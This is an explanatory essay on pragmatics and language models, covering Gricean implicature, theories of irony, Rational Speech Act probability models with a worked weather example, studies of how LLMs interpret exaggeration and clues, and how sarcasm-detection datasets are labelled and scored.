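# Whether language models can understand irony, figurative language and implied meaning

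## What irony, metaphor and hints ask of a listener

Speakers often mean something other than what their words literally say. A person who answers an invitation with "I have to work" is declining it, and a person who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour does not think the weather is lovely. Pragmatics is the study of what speakers mean beyond the literal content of their words, and of how listeners work it out. For decades the subject was about people, but it now also applies to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models learn from text, and people address them as indirectly as they address each other. Judging whether a model can understand irony, figures of speech and hints first requires knowing what it takes to understand them.

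Verbal irony, as in the remark about the weather, means saying something one plainly does not endorse, often the opposite of what one thinks, and intending the listener to notice. Sarcasm is verbal irony with a target, usually a person the speaker wants to criticise. In an example from *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children*, someone sees a completely burned roast chicken and says, "Congratulations, perfect cooking!" Few people distinguish the two words in practice. For *Interpreting Verbal Irony*, Ghosh, Musi and colleagues (2019) collected ironic tweets by searching for #irony, #sarcasm and #sarcastic, since they could not assume that Twitter users saw a difference.

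In figurative language, words do not carry their ordinary meaning. A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, as in "My new coworker is a block of ice", an example from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022). Hyperbole is exaggeration not meant literally, such as "I've told you a million times." An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning speakers learn as a whole, such as "spill the beans" for giving away a secret. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it, such as the refusal in "I have to work".

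These categories overlap. "Fat chance" began as irony and "deep difficulties" as metaphor, but the pragmatics theorists Sperber and Wilson suggest in *Irony and relevance* (1998) that hearers now interpret such phrases automatically, though a suitable context can make them notice the original irony or metaphor again. A correct reading of a stock phrase is therefore weak evidence that a person or machine inferred its meaning.

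### Grice's maxims, and one of them broken

Most later work starts from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he observed that talk is normally cooperative and formulated the cooperative principle that each participant should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle.

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
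- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

He thought these expectations also apply outside speech. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six.

Speakers can fail to follow a maxim in several ways. A liar breaks one quietly and so misleads the listener. Someone who says "my lips are sealed" opts out. A speaker may also flout a maxim, which means breaking it so blatantly that the listener is bound to notice. Grice's best-known example is a reference letter that a teacher writes for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher praises only the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials.

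The reader can reason that the letter breaks the maxim of Quantity, because it says far less than a reference should. The writer is not refusing to cooperate, because then he need not have written at all. He cannot lack information, because the man is his pupil, and he knows that the reader wants more. He must therefore want to convey something he is reluctant to write down. That makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy, and he can expect the reader to work this out, so this is what he has implied.

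To work out an implicature, a listener needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and some background knowledge about references. The listener must also assume that the speaker has all of this and knows that they share it, which later writers call common ground. Grice held that a listener may grasp an implicature intuitively, without consciously running through the steps, provided that an argument could replace the intuition. Cognitive scientists have since recast the argument as a probability calculation, the Rational Speech Act model. Grice also allowed that an implicature may be indefinite, a possibility left out of test questions with a single correct option. If a man says of a friend who works in a bank that he "hasn't been to prison yet", he may be hinting that the friend is easily tempted, or that the friend's colleagues are treacherous, and there may be no way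 to settle which.

Metaphor works the same way, by flouting the maxim of Quality. "You are the cream in my coffee" is false of any person, and its negation is too obvious to be worth conveying, so the listener looks for a way in which the person resembles cream. Grice noticed that a speaker can also use the metaphor ironically, in which case the listener first reaches "you are my pride and joy" and from that infers "you are my bane".

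### Three accounts of irony

*Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Sun and Guan, 2026) opens with an audience member who remarks, "What a brilliant performance," after a disastrous opera debut. Hardly anyone would miss the irony, but theorists disagree about what exactly the listener has noticed.

In Grice's account, the listener notices that the remark is obviously false. The speaker cannot believe that the performance was brilliant, and knows that the audience can see this. Unless the remark is pointless, the speaker must mean something related to it, and the most obviously related proposition is its negation, that the performance was not brilliant. Grice later added that irony expresses a hostile or derogatory judgment, or a feeling such as contempt.

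Sperber and Wilson think that the reversal of meaning explains very little. If both people sat through the opera, the listener already knows that it was bad, and a speaker who only wanted to say so could have said it directly. On their echoic account, the speaker echoes a thought that she attributes to someone else, or to her earlier self, in order to mock it. The listener must work out whose thought it is and recognize the mocking attitude. The thought might come from a friend who promised a brilliant evening. If nobody did, the speaker can still echo the general hope that performances will go well, because Sperber and Wilson count hopes and norms among the things one can echo.

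This account covers irony in which the speaker doesn't mean the opposite of what they say. A mother who looks at a filthy bedroom and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean" is telling the truth. The account also explains why people mostly use irony to blame by seeming to praise. Norms and hopes are nearly always positive, so a speaker can always echo them, but a speaker can echo a negative thought only if someone has had it. "John was certainly knocked out early", said after John has reached a tennis semi-final, is ironic only if someone had expected or wanted him to lose in the first round.

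Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, pointed out that their account requires something earlier for the ironist to echo, while the traditional account does not, and they gave people stories to read. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, report that readers were more likely to find irony in "We are definitely lost!", said by a speaker who had found her way, if the story already contained the worry "We are getting lost!" This suggests that an echo helps readers recognize irony, but it is harder to establish that irony always requires one. If universal desires can count as the source, a source can nearly always be found when the ironic words are positive.

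The psychologists Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, proposed that an ironic speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgement addressing an uninitiated audience, and intends her real listener to see through the pretence. At the opera, the listener must recognise that the speaker is playing a gushing opera-goer who has noticed nothing, and that she is inviting him to laugh at people like that and at anyone who would believe them. On this account the speaker mocks people and their words, whereas on the echoic account she mocks a thought. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some theorists see no real difference between echo and pretence, and that others have combined the two accounts.

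Evidence from ordinary hearers does not settle the dispute. Ghosh and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite 1,000 ironic tweets, five workers per tweet, to state what the writer meant. In a sample of 500 rewrites, 42% swapped in a word of opposite meaning and 28% added a negation. This seems to support Grice, though the instructions may well have steered people by including a dictionary definition of irony that mentions "the opposite of the literal meaning". A minority of rewrites took other forms. A tweet that announced a tiny income and a plan to buy a yacht became "I am so poor", and some remarks became wishes about how things should have gone. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that the theories complement each other.

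### Thoughts about thoughts

In all three accounts, the listener reasons about the speaker's mind. Psychologists call this general ability theory of mind. First-order theory of mind concerns what someone thinks ("she thinks the performance was terrible"), and second-order concerns what someone thinks another person thinks ("she thinks I know it was terrible").

Happé (1993), in *Communicative competence and theory of mind in autism*, used these orders to predict which figures of speech a person can understand. A simile should require no theory of mind, because it can be read as a literal comparison. A metaphor should require the first order, because the listener has to work out what the speaker means beyond the literal words. Irony should require the second, because the speaker is expressing a thought about a thought that she attributes to someone. According to Mazzarella and Noveck (2021),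 in *Pragmatics and mind reading*, Happé's experiments with autistic and non-autistic young people largely, but not completely, supported these predictions.

Comparing irony with lying also shows why a listener needs second-order reasoning. In a story by Guo and colleagues, Amy and Cathy sing off key in an opera while the audience whispers and chuckles. Afterwards Amy says, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." This is irony if she says it to Cathy, a lie if she says it to a strict director who may dismiss singers for their mistakes, and an error if she failed to notice how badly things went. The sentence clashes with the facts equally in every version. Amy believes it only in the error. In the lie she wants the director to believe it, while in the irony she wants Cathy to see that she doesn't believe it herself. So the listener cannot identify irony from the clash alone and must also judge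 what the speaker wants the listener to think. Children appear to arrive at these readings in roughly the order of error, lie and irony. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe studies in which younger children took irony for a mistake, older ones took it for a lie, and children reliably told irony from deception only at about 13.

Mazzarella and Pouscoulous nevertheless doubt the standard explanation. Metaphors are often blatantly false too, and speakers do not mean them to be believed literally, yet skill with metaphor does not correlate with second-order theory of mind in the same way. Counting orders of theory of mind also does not explain how a listener reaches the ironic reading. They propose that the listener must infer that the speaker has judged a thought false or foolish, a skill similar to the one people use to guard against misinformation.

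Studies of children give mixed evidence on whether understanding irony depends on reasoning about other people's beliefs. In a 2008 study of children aged 5, 7 and 9, Filippova and Astington found that success on a second-order false-belief task (working out one character's mistaken belief about another's belief) predicted irony understanding even after they controlled for age, memory and vocabulary. Oshchepkova, Kartushina and Kovyazina (2025), in *Understanding of ironic and literal utterances in 4–9-year-old typically developing children*, tested 267 Russian children and found that age and memory for spoken material predicted irony understanding, while a theory-of-mind score did not. Their test had only three ironic items, all using the same remark, "Good job!", so it could easily have missed a real effect. It seems safe to say that understanding irony requires judging what the speaker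 believes and wants others to believe, but it is less clear that false-belief tasks measure the same ability.

### What text can teach, and what a test can show

A language model first learns to predict text. Engineers run an enormous amount of text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) at each point. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Further training on instructions paired with good responses trains the model to answer a question instead of just continuing it. In preference training, people or other models judge which of several answers is better, and the procedure makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

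Writers seldom explain their irony, so training text rarely pairs a remark with the intention behind it, but it does contain clues. Hu and colleagues point out that "It's cold in here" may precede a sentence in which somebody closes a window, and that an ironic remark may appear among descriptions of annoyed characters or use cheerful words about miserable events. A network could learn from such clues which interpretations fit which contexts. Whether that would amount to inferring what a speaker means is a further question. Some philosophers and linguists argue that text alone cannot teach meaning at all. Experiments can also address the question, though it matters which claim a given experiment supports.

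The most modest claim is that a model answers correctly on a particular test. A model that reads the opera scene might answer that the speaker disliked the performance, but a crude rule that treats praise after a bad event as irony would produce the same answer. Guo and colleagues object that tests which score only "ironic" or "not ironic" don't show whether a model understands the irony or follows such a rule.

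The claim that the model gives right answers on new kinds of cases is stronger. The crude rule does not cover the remark that a tennis player was "certainly knocked out early", where the words are negative and the event is good. A model that interprets this remark correctly after seeing only ironic praise has learned something more general, although that may still be just a larger set of patterns.

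The strongest claim is that the model reaches its answers by using what the speaker believes and what she wants the listener to believe. An experimenter can test this by keeping the remark and the events fixed and changing only the speaker's situation. Guo and colleagues did this by having Amy speak to Cathy, to the director, or to Bob, who spent the evening in a bar and doesn't know how the show went. A reader who follows Amy's intentions should change the verdict when her situation changes, unlike one who relies on the clash between her words and the facts. Even a changed verdict leaves some doubt, because a model could take a director who dismisses people as a cue that a lie is coming, without tracking what Amy intends.

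People are an imperfect standard here. In *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony*, Zhao, Jiang and Gai (2026) found that 10-year-olds recognised both the speaker's dissatisfaction and the intended criticism in 83% of their responses to ironic stories, compared with 40% for 6-year-olds. But only about two in five of the older children's responses adequately explained the remark. Hu and colleagues observe that it is also not known how often adults reason explicitly about a speaker's mind and how often they rely on simpler heuristics. Sometimes relying on cues would not by itself make a model different from people.

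## Working out what a speaker means as a probability calculation

Someone who reads Grice's reference letter wonders why the teacher wrote so little and settles on the explanation that makes the letter least surprising. Bayes' rule turns this kind of reasoning, from an observation to its likely cause, into a probability calculation. The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman applied it to speech in 2012, in what became the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. The model's predictions are numerical, so researchers can compare them with the answers of people and now of language models.

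### Two listeners and a speaker

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set the model out in three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, L₀, who takes words at face value. On hearing an utterance u, this listener rules out every state of the world s in which u is false and keeps her earlier beliefs about the rest:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

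Here L₀(s | u) is the probability the listener gives to s after hearing u, and P(s), the prior, is the probability she gave it before. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each result by the total of all the results gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Next comes a speaker, S₁, who knows the true state and picks words that will lead the literal listener to it:

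S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and α sets how strongly the speaker favors the best option. If C(u) is 0 for every utterance and α is 1, the formula reduces to S₁(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u), so if one phrase is twice as likely as another to convey the meaning, the speaker is twice as likely to choose it.

The pragmatic listener, L₁, then applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

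L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table, and a speaker may use one word to pick one out. She says "blue". A literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. A pragmatic listener also considers what else she could have said. If she meant the circle, she could have said "circle", which fits only that object, so she would say "blue" only one time in three. If she meant the blue square, her only options were "blue" and "square", each of which fits two objects, so she would say "blue" half the time. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

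Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. They also warn against reading the layers as mental steps. The model describes the problem that listeners solve without specifying how the brain solves it.

### Letting the speaker answer a different question

This basic model can narrow the meaning of "blue" to "blue square", but it cannot produce irony. If the weather is amazing, "the weather is terrible" is false, so the literal listener who hears it gives amazing weather a probability of 0. A speaker who wants to convey amazing weather will therefore never say it. The pragmatic listener multiplies her prior by the speaker's probability of 0, so she also rules out amazing weather, however likely she thought it was beforehand.

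Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, got round this with two changes. They added the speaker's feeling, a, to the meaning, and they let the speaker have different goals, g. She may care whether the listener learns the facts, the feeling or both. Linguists call this the question under discussion. The speaker now needs the literal listener to be right only about the part that matters for her goal, written g(s, a):

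S₁(u | s, a, g) ∝ L₀(g(s, a) | u) × exp(−C(u))

The pragmatic listener doesn't know the goal, so she adds up over all the possible ones:

L₁(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ P(g) × S₁(u | s, a, g), summing over g

If a man says his electric kettle cost 10,000 dollars, a literal listener would believe the price and conclude that he is upset about it. The listener would be wrong about the price but may be right about his mood, so exaggerating works very well if his mood is all he wants to convey. A pragmatic listener knows that kettles almost never cost that much, so she infers that he was probably talking about his mood and that he paid some lower price that still annoyed him.

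To test the model, Kao and colleagues asked 120 people online to read short scenes in which a buyer states the price of a kettle, a watch or a laptop, and then to rate how likely various real prices were. Separate groups of 30 had supplied the priors by rating how likely each price was and how likely a buyer was to find it expensive. The model's probabilities correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.968 (a perfect correlation would be 1). The model also reproduced the pragmatic halo, people's tendency to interpret "50 dollars" as roughly 50 and "51 dollars" as exactly 51. This required assuming that speakers sometimes want only to be approximately right and that round numbers take less effort to say.

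In another experiment, 160 people learned both the real price and what the buyer said. They thought he was more likely to find the item expensive if he exaggerated the price than if he stated it truthfully. The correlation between the model and people's ratings was lower here, at 0.775, but the ratings were noisy, and those from one half of the participants had a correlation of only 0.833 with those from the other half.

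Kao and colleagues tuned two settings to the human answers, which improves the fit. But the price estimates came from people who had heard no exaggeration, and removing parts of the model had the expected effects. Without a choice of speaker goals, the model produced only literal interpretations. With all prices set as equally likely beforehand, it no longer treated "1,000 dollars" as a greater exaggeration for a kettle than for a laptop.

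### A worked example of irony

A speaker's goal of showing whether she is pleased or displeased is enough to explain exaggeration but not irony, because "terrible" suggests displeasure and is therefore a bad way to show pleasure. Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, noticed that emotions also differ in intensity, which psychologists call arousal. Someone delighted by a glorious day and someone appalled by a storm both feel strongly. If a speaker wants only to show that she feels strongly, "terrible" works as well as "amazing".

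A small invented example shows the whole calculation. Two friends look out of a window, and one says, "The weather is terrible!" Based on what she can see, the listener gives a probability of 0.02 to the weather being terrible, 0.38 to it being ordinary and 0.60 to it being amazing. People feel strongly about terrible or amazing weather with probability 0.9, and about ordinary weather with probability 0.1. The speaker can say "terrible", "ordinary" or "amazing". She wants to convey either what the weather is like or how strongly she feels about it, with probability 0.5 each. There is no penalty for using any of the words, and α is 1.

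If her goal is the facts, she says "terrible" only when the weather is terrible.

If the speaker wants to convey how strongly she feels, she chooses each word in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would infer her feeling from it. That listener would infer a strong feeling from "terrible", "ordinary" and "amazing" with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. A speaker with a strong feeling therefore says "terrible" with probability 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9), or 0.474. For a weak feeling, the listener's probabilities are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, so she says "terrible" with probability 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1), or 0.091.

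On an amazing day her feeling is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. With this goal she thus says "terrible" with probability 0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 × 0.091, or 0.435. The figure is the same for a terrible day, and for an ordinary one it is 0.129. The listener multiplies each by the prior and by 0.5 for the goal:

| Weather | Prior | Weight if the goal is the facts | Weight if the goal is the feeling | Total | Listener's belief |
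|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.0044 | 0.0144 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary | 0.38 | 0 | 0.0245 | 0.0245 | 0.14 |
| Amazing | 0.60 | 0 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 | 0.77 |

The listener hears "terrible" and concludes that the weather is probably amazing. She also assigns a probability of 0.89 to the speaker feeling strongly about it. If we swap the prior probabilities of terrible and amazing weather, as on a stormy day, she assigns a probability of 0.94 to the literal meaning of the same sentence.

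The listener's interpretation depends on her friend's words as well as on the weather she can see. If her friend had said "ordinary" on the fine day, she would have given ordinary weather a probability of 0.89. Her interpretation also depends on the kind of feeling her friend might want to express. Suppose the second goal were to show pleasure or displeasure, and terrible, ordinary and amazing weather pleased people with probability 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 respectively. If she heard "terrible" on the fine day, she would then give ordinary weather a probability of 0.76 and amazing weather only 0.05, so she would take the remark as an exaggerated complaint.

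### How people read ironic remarks about the weather

Kao and Goodman tested the idea with nine weather pictures, three sunny, three cloudy and three with rain or snow. First, 49 people judged how a woman named Ann, looking out at each scene, would rate the weather and how likely she was to feel each of seven emotions. A statistical analysis of the emotion ratings found two main dimensions, which matched pleasantness and intensity. Then 59 other people saw the same pictures with a remark from Ann, such as "The weather is terrible!", and judged what she really thought and felt. They also rated how ironic she was being, and for that remark the average rating was 0.90 with one of the sunny pictures and 0.15 with one of the bad-weather pictures.

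The next table shows how well several versions of the model matched the participants' answers across the 45 combinations of picture and remark. The last row is an estimate of the best score any model could get, given the noise in the answers.

| Version | Weather | Pleased or displeased | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the words, uses only the picture | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
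| Speaker may convey the facts or pleasure | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Speaker may also convey strength of feeling | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Best possible | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The full model does best on every measure, but the second row shows that someone who never heard Ann speak would still get most of the answers roughly right, because everybody can see the weather. The full model improves most clearly on judging whether Ann is pleased, which is also the point of an ironic remark. Adding pleasure alone made those judgments worse than ignoring Ann altogether. Kao and Goodman also fitted the probabilities of the three goals to the same answers they were trying to predict, so the experiment doesn't show independently that people expect speakers to talk about intensity.

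Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model captures neither the echo nor the pretence that other theories treat as central to irony. Nothing built into the model favours blaming by seeming to praise over the reverse, either. In the worked example, "amazing" said in a storm and "terrible" said in sunshine have the same 0.77 probability of being ironic. Any preference would have to come from the priors, or from something like the norms that Sperber and Wilson think an ironist echoes.

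### Rhetorical strategies in place of feelings

Weather remarks usually express some feeling about the weather, but it is hard to list in advance every feeling that might lie behind an ironic remark about a pupil, a meal or a meeting. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, drop the feelings and have the listener ask which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using, such as literal speech, irony or hyperbole. Each strategy r has its own rule, f, for which meanings m fit an utterance u in a context c. In a blizzard, the rule for irony matches "the weather is amazing" with terrible weather, and the rule for hyperbole matches it with weather that is merely good. The literal listener uses this rule where the old one used plain truth:

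L₀(m | c, u, r) ∝ f(r, c, m, u) × P(m | c)

The speaker and pragmatic listener follow as before, once for each strategy. The listener then averages the results, weighting each strategy by how likely it is in this context:

L₁(m | c, u) = Σ P(r | c, u) × L₁(m | c, u, r), summing over r

(RSA)² and the version with feelings fit the older human data about equally well. For prices, the average gap between predicted and human probabilities was 0.047 for (RSA)² and 0.044 for the version with feelings. For the weather, it was 0.123 and 0.128. The small advantage on weather means little, because a neural network had learned the rules for (RSA)² from part of the human answers, and the weights came from people's irony ratings. (RSA)² also explains less. Kao and Goodman derived the reversal of meaning from a speaker's wish to show strong feeling. (RSA)² makes the reversal part of the definition of irony,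 as Grice did, and doesn't explain why anyone would speak that way.

Unlike the earlier version, the new one can work with a language model on all sorts of scenes. In one scene from the test by Hu and colleagues, a teacher tells the principal about a new student who did badly on her entrance exam: "This one is really sharp." Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, assigned a probability of 0.99 to the reading that the student is smart. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues used it to estimate all the inputs to the formulas: how likely each meaning is before anyone speaks, how likely the remark is to be ironic, and what it would mean if it were. A second small model, Llama-8B, generated 50 other things the speaker might have said.

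They tested the combination on 25 ironic scenes and 25 literal ones. On the ironic scenes, Mistral alone gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.48, and every version with strategies raised this above 0.8. On the literal scenes, the version that did best overall averaged 0.77, compared with 0.95 for Mistral alone. Once irony was raised as a possibility, Mistral overestimated its likelihood, giving literal speech a probability of only 0.55 even when the speaker was sincere.

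Most of the improvement didn't come from reasoning about the speaker. The literal listener had the best overall score, 0.85, when told to consider strategies, while the full pragmatic listener scored 0.84. Where the pragmatic listener improved on the literal one, the gain came mainly from the prior over meanings. Part of the problem was the alternatives, which for the sharp student included lines Llama wrote such as "Her scores were well below average." A speaker with many plain ways to express the intended meaning has less reason to choose the ironic one, so the calculation gave the correct answer a lower probability.

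### Whether language models behave like these listeners

A language model might also reason this way without added formulas. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on the kettle, watch and laptop scenes. When asked directly for the probability of each price, the models gave answers that correlated with people's at 0.41, 0.53 and 0.37 respectively. They tended to treat the stated price as the true one, though Claude did so less as prices rose. All three reversed the halo effect, interpreting round prices as more exact than non-round ones. None matched people's judgments of how strongly an exaggerated price suggests that the buyer is annoyed.

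Yet the models' probability estimates were close to people's, both for how likely each price was (correlations of 0.89 to 0.93) and for how likely a buyer was to find a price expensive (0.78 to 0.97). When Tsvilodub and colleagues put the models' estimates into the RSA formulas, the results had a correlation above 0.9 with human interpretations. They concluded that the models had the knowledge a listener needs but failed to use it. A prompt that walked the models through a similar example raised the correlations between the models' own interpretations and people's to between 0.56 and 0.60, still well below those the formulas produced.

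These numbers probably overstate the gap somewhat. The researchers tuned the formulas to the human data, including a correction for the way people use rating scales, but made no such adjustments to the models' direct answers. Gemini's answers, for instance, clustered at the two ends of the scale, which lowers a correlation regardless of how the model interprets the price. But the reversed halo is a qualitative difference that poor use of the scale wouldn't by itself produce.

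Newer models did much better in a different task. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, adapted a party game for two players. One player sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a short clue, and the other guesses the number. For 70 on the scale from hot to cold, one person gave the clue "early winter", and other people guessed 76 on average. They used 50 pairs of opposites with two target numbers each, and recruited 708 people to write clues and make guesses. They then tested models of several sizes, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

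When guessing, the largest models came close to human accuracy, and the average guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated with people's at above 0.9. Adding the RSA formulas did not significantly improve accuracy. The models often already considered alternative clues when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. But their guesses clustered too tightly. When forty people hear "early winter", their guesses spread over a range of plausible temperatures, whereas a model puts most of its probability on a few numbers.

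This result conflicts with the one for prices less than it seems to. Qiu and colleagues obtained their high correlations from average guesses, while Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probability of each price. The models playing the party game also fell short on whole distributions. In addition, the game seldom requires players to reject the literal meaning of a phrase. "Early winter" really is fairly cold, whereas a kettle said to have "cost 10,000 dollars" actually cost far less. Good guesses in the game are therefore evidence that models grasp fine differences in what words suggest, but only weak evidence about whether they understand irony or exaggeration.

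Giving clues was harder, and the formulas helped with it. Qiu and colleagues had a language model propose 32 clues, then weighted each by how likely a listener, simulated by the same kind of model, was to guess the right number from it. When the target was 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen3 32B first offered "jeans", and people guessed 84. With the weighting it chose "novella", and they guessed 49. A person's clue, "Hollywood movie", led to a guess of 59. Across all the problems, human guessers missed the target by an average of 15.5 points with the model's unweighted clues, 11.9 with its weighted clues, and 9.0 with clues written by people. When the model reasoned in writing first, the error for weighted clues fell to 11.6.

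When Qwen itself did the guessing, the order changed. Its own best clues gave an error of 6.8, compared with 9.9 for the human clues, so Qwen was the better speaker by that measure. The weighting had selected clues that suit a listener like Qwen, and people interpret clues somewhat differently.

### Where the priors and the alternatives come from

The formulas specify how a listener combines beliefs about the world with the other things the speaker might have said, but modellers have to supply both. Kao and colleagues had to ask people about kettle prices, and they allowed their speaker only ten prices to choose from. Scontras and colleagues describe the choice of alternative utterances as an open problem with no settled practice. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) attributes the difficulty to world knowledge, because which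 alternatives matter in open-ended talk depends on common sense, social conventions and much else that nobody can list.

The result depends on the list of words the speaker can choose from. Suppose the speaker in the worked example has ten interchangeable words for amazing weather ("fantastic", "glorious" and so on) instead of one. The probability that a listener who hears "terrible" assigns to amazing weather then falls from 0.77 to 0.55, though neither the weather nor the speaker's feelings have changed. Llama's literal paraphrases distorted the results in the irony scenes in a similar way.

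Language models seem an obvious source for the missing pieces. They already estimate priors fairly well, at least for common household goods, but they are less reliable at estimating what a speaker would say. When Tsvilodub and colleagues took those probabilities from language models too, the correlation with human responses fell from above 0.9 to between 0.76 and 0.80. The quality of the alternatives a model generates depends heavily on the prompt. When Llama was shown only the scene, it mostly restated the obvious. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest asking the model for an utterance that fits each possible meaning, which should give a more varied list. In the party game, where the model proposed clues for a particular number, longer lists led to better final clues. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) also uses language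 models to generate alternatives, with one list for a speaker who knows her goal and another for a listener who does not.

The researcher still chooses the goals Ann might have, such as showing how strongly she feels, and the strategies she might use, such as irony. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tried to have an algorithm discover the strategies by grouping similar cases, but it did worse than the list they had written by hand. A listener in an ordinary conversation has no such list and must notice unprompted that a remark might be ironic.

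## Detecting sarcasm in real posts: whose label counts, and how models score

Computer scientists have mostly treated sarcasm detection as a sorting task. A program labels a tweet or forum comment "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic", and researchers compare its answers with labels someone has already given the posts. This is easier than noticing sarcasm unprompted in a conversation, because the question raises the possibility of sarcasm. But it is also harder, because the program usually sees a single post by a stranger, without the earlier conversation or the events the remark was about.

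### Accuracy and F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of posts a program labels correctly, but it can mislead when sarcasm is rare. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, had three outside readers judge 459 tweets whose writers had already said whether they were being sarcastic. The majority verdicts were as follows.

| | Readers said "sarcastic" | Readers said "not sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|
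| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The readers were right about 383 of the 459 tweets (83%). A program that always answered "not sarcastic" would be right about 81%.

F1 avoids this by combining two other numbers. Precision is the share of posts flagged as sarcastic that really are, here 61 of 111, or 0.55. Recall is the share of the sarcastic posts that get flagged, here 61 of 87, or 0.70. The formula is

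F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which gives the readers 0.616. The program that always says "not sarcastic" now scores 0. One that always says "sarcastic" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.19, so it scores 0.32. If half the tweets had been sarcastic, it would have scored 0.67 with no more skill, so an F1 means little unless one also knows how common sarcasm is in the data.

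Many papers instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for sarcastic posts and the F1 for non-sarcastic posts. The readers' macro-F1 is 0.76, so the same answers can be reported as 0.62 in one paper and 0.76 in another.

### Hashtags, outside readers and authors

The easiest labels to collect are the writers' own tags. Researchers gather tweets marked #sarcasm, or Reddit comments marked "/s", delete the tag and count untagged posts as sincere. This produces large datasets, such as a Reddit collection of 154,702 comments that Oprea and Magdy used. But someone who writes "#sarcasm annoys me!" is talking about sarcasm rather than using it, and many sarcastic people never add a tag. None of the 777 sarcastic tweets in *iSarcasm* had one. Writers may also be most likely to add a tag when they fear readers will miss the sarcasm, in which case deleting it removes the clue they thought readers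 needed.

Another method is to have outside annotators vote on whether a post is sarcastic. This measures perceived sarcasm, which can differ from what the author intended. Annotators also disagree with each other. Agreement between pairs of the three readers was 0.36 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled, they disagreed with the Americans more than annotators of the same nationality disagreed with each other.

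Sarcasm hashtags and human annotators can disagree widely about the same posts. For a well-known 2013 dataset, Riloff and colleagues collected tweets with and without sarcasm hashtags, hid the hashtags and asked annotators to judge whether each tweet was sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 831 of the tagged tweets, and the annotators had labelled 58% of them not sarcastic. Scored against the hashtags, the annotators would have an F1 of only 0.57.

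Oprea and Magdy's solution was to have Twitter users label their own tweets. Each user submitted one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets, explained why the first was sarcastic and rewrote it to say the same thing plainly. A linguist then removed cases where the explanation made no sense. Of the three methods, this comes closest to capturing what the speaker meant, but it still introduces errors. People choose which tweets to submit, and they may misremember what they intended. They also use the word "sarcastic" loosely. The linguist classed only 324 of the 777 tweets as sarcasm in the narrow sense of a critical remark that contradicts the facts. The rest included irony without an obvious target, satire, rhetorical questions and exaggeration, such as a joke that the worst part of quitting cigarettes is meeting old schoolmates at a vape shop.

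The best label depends on the purpose. Oprea and Magdy suggest that someone studying public opinion needs to know what authors meant, while someone looking for hate speech also needs to know how an audience might take a post. The author's label is the natural choice for judging whether a model understands speakers, but it is also the label that a reader with only the text is least likely to match.

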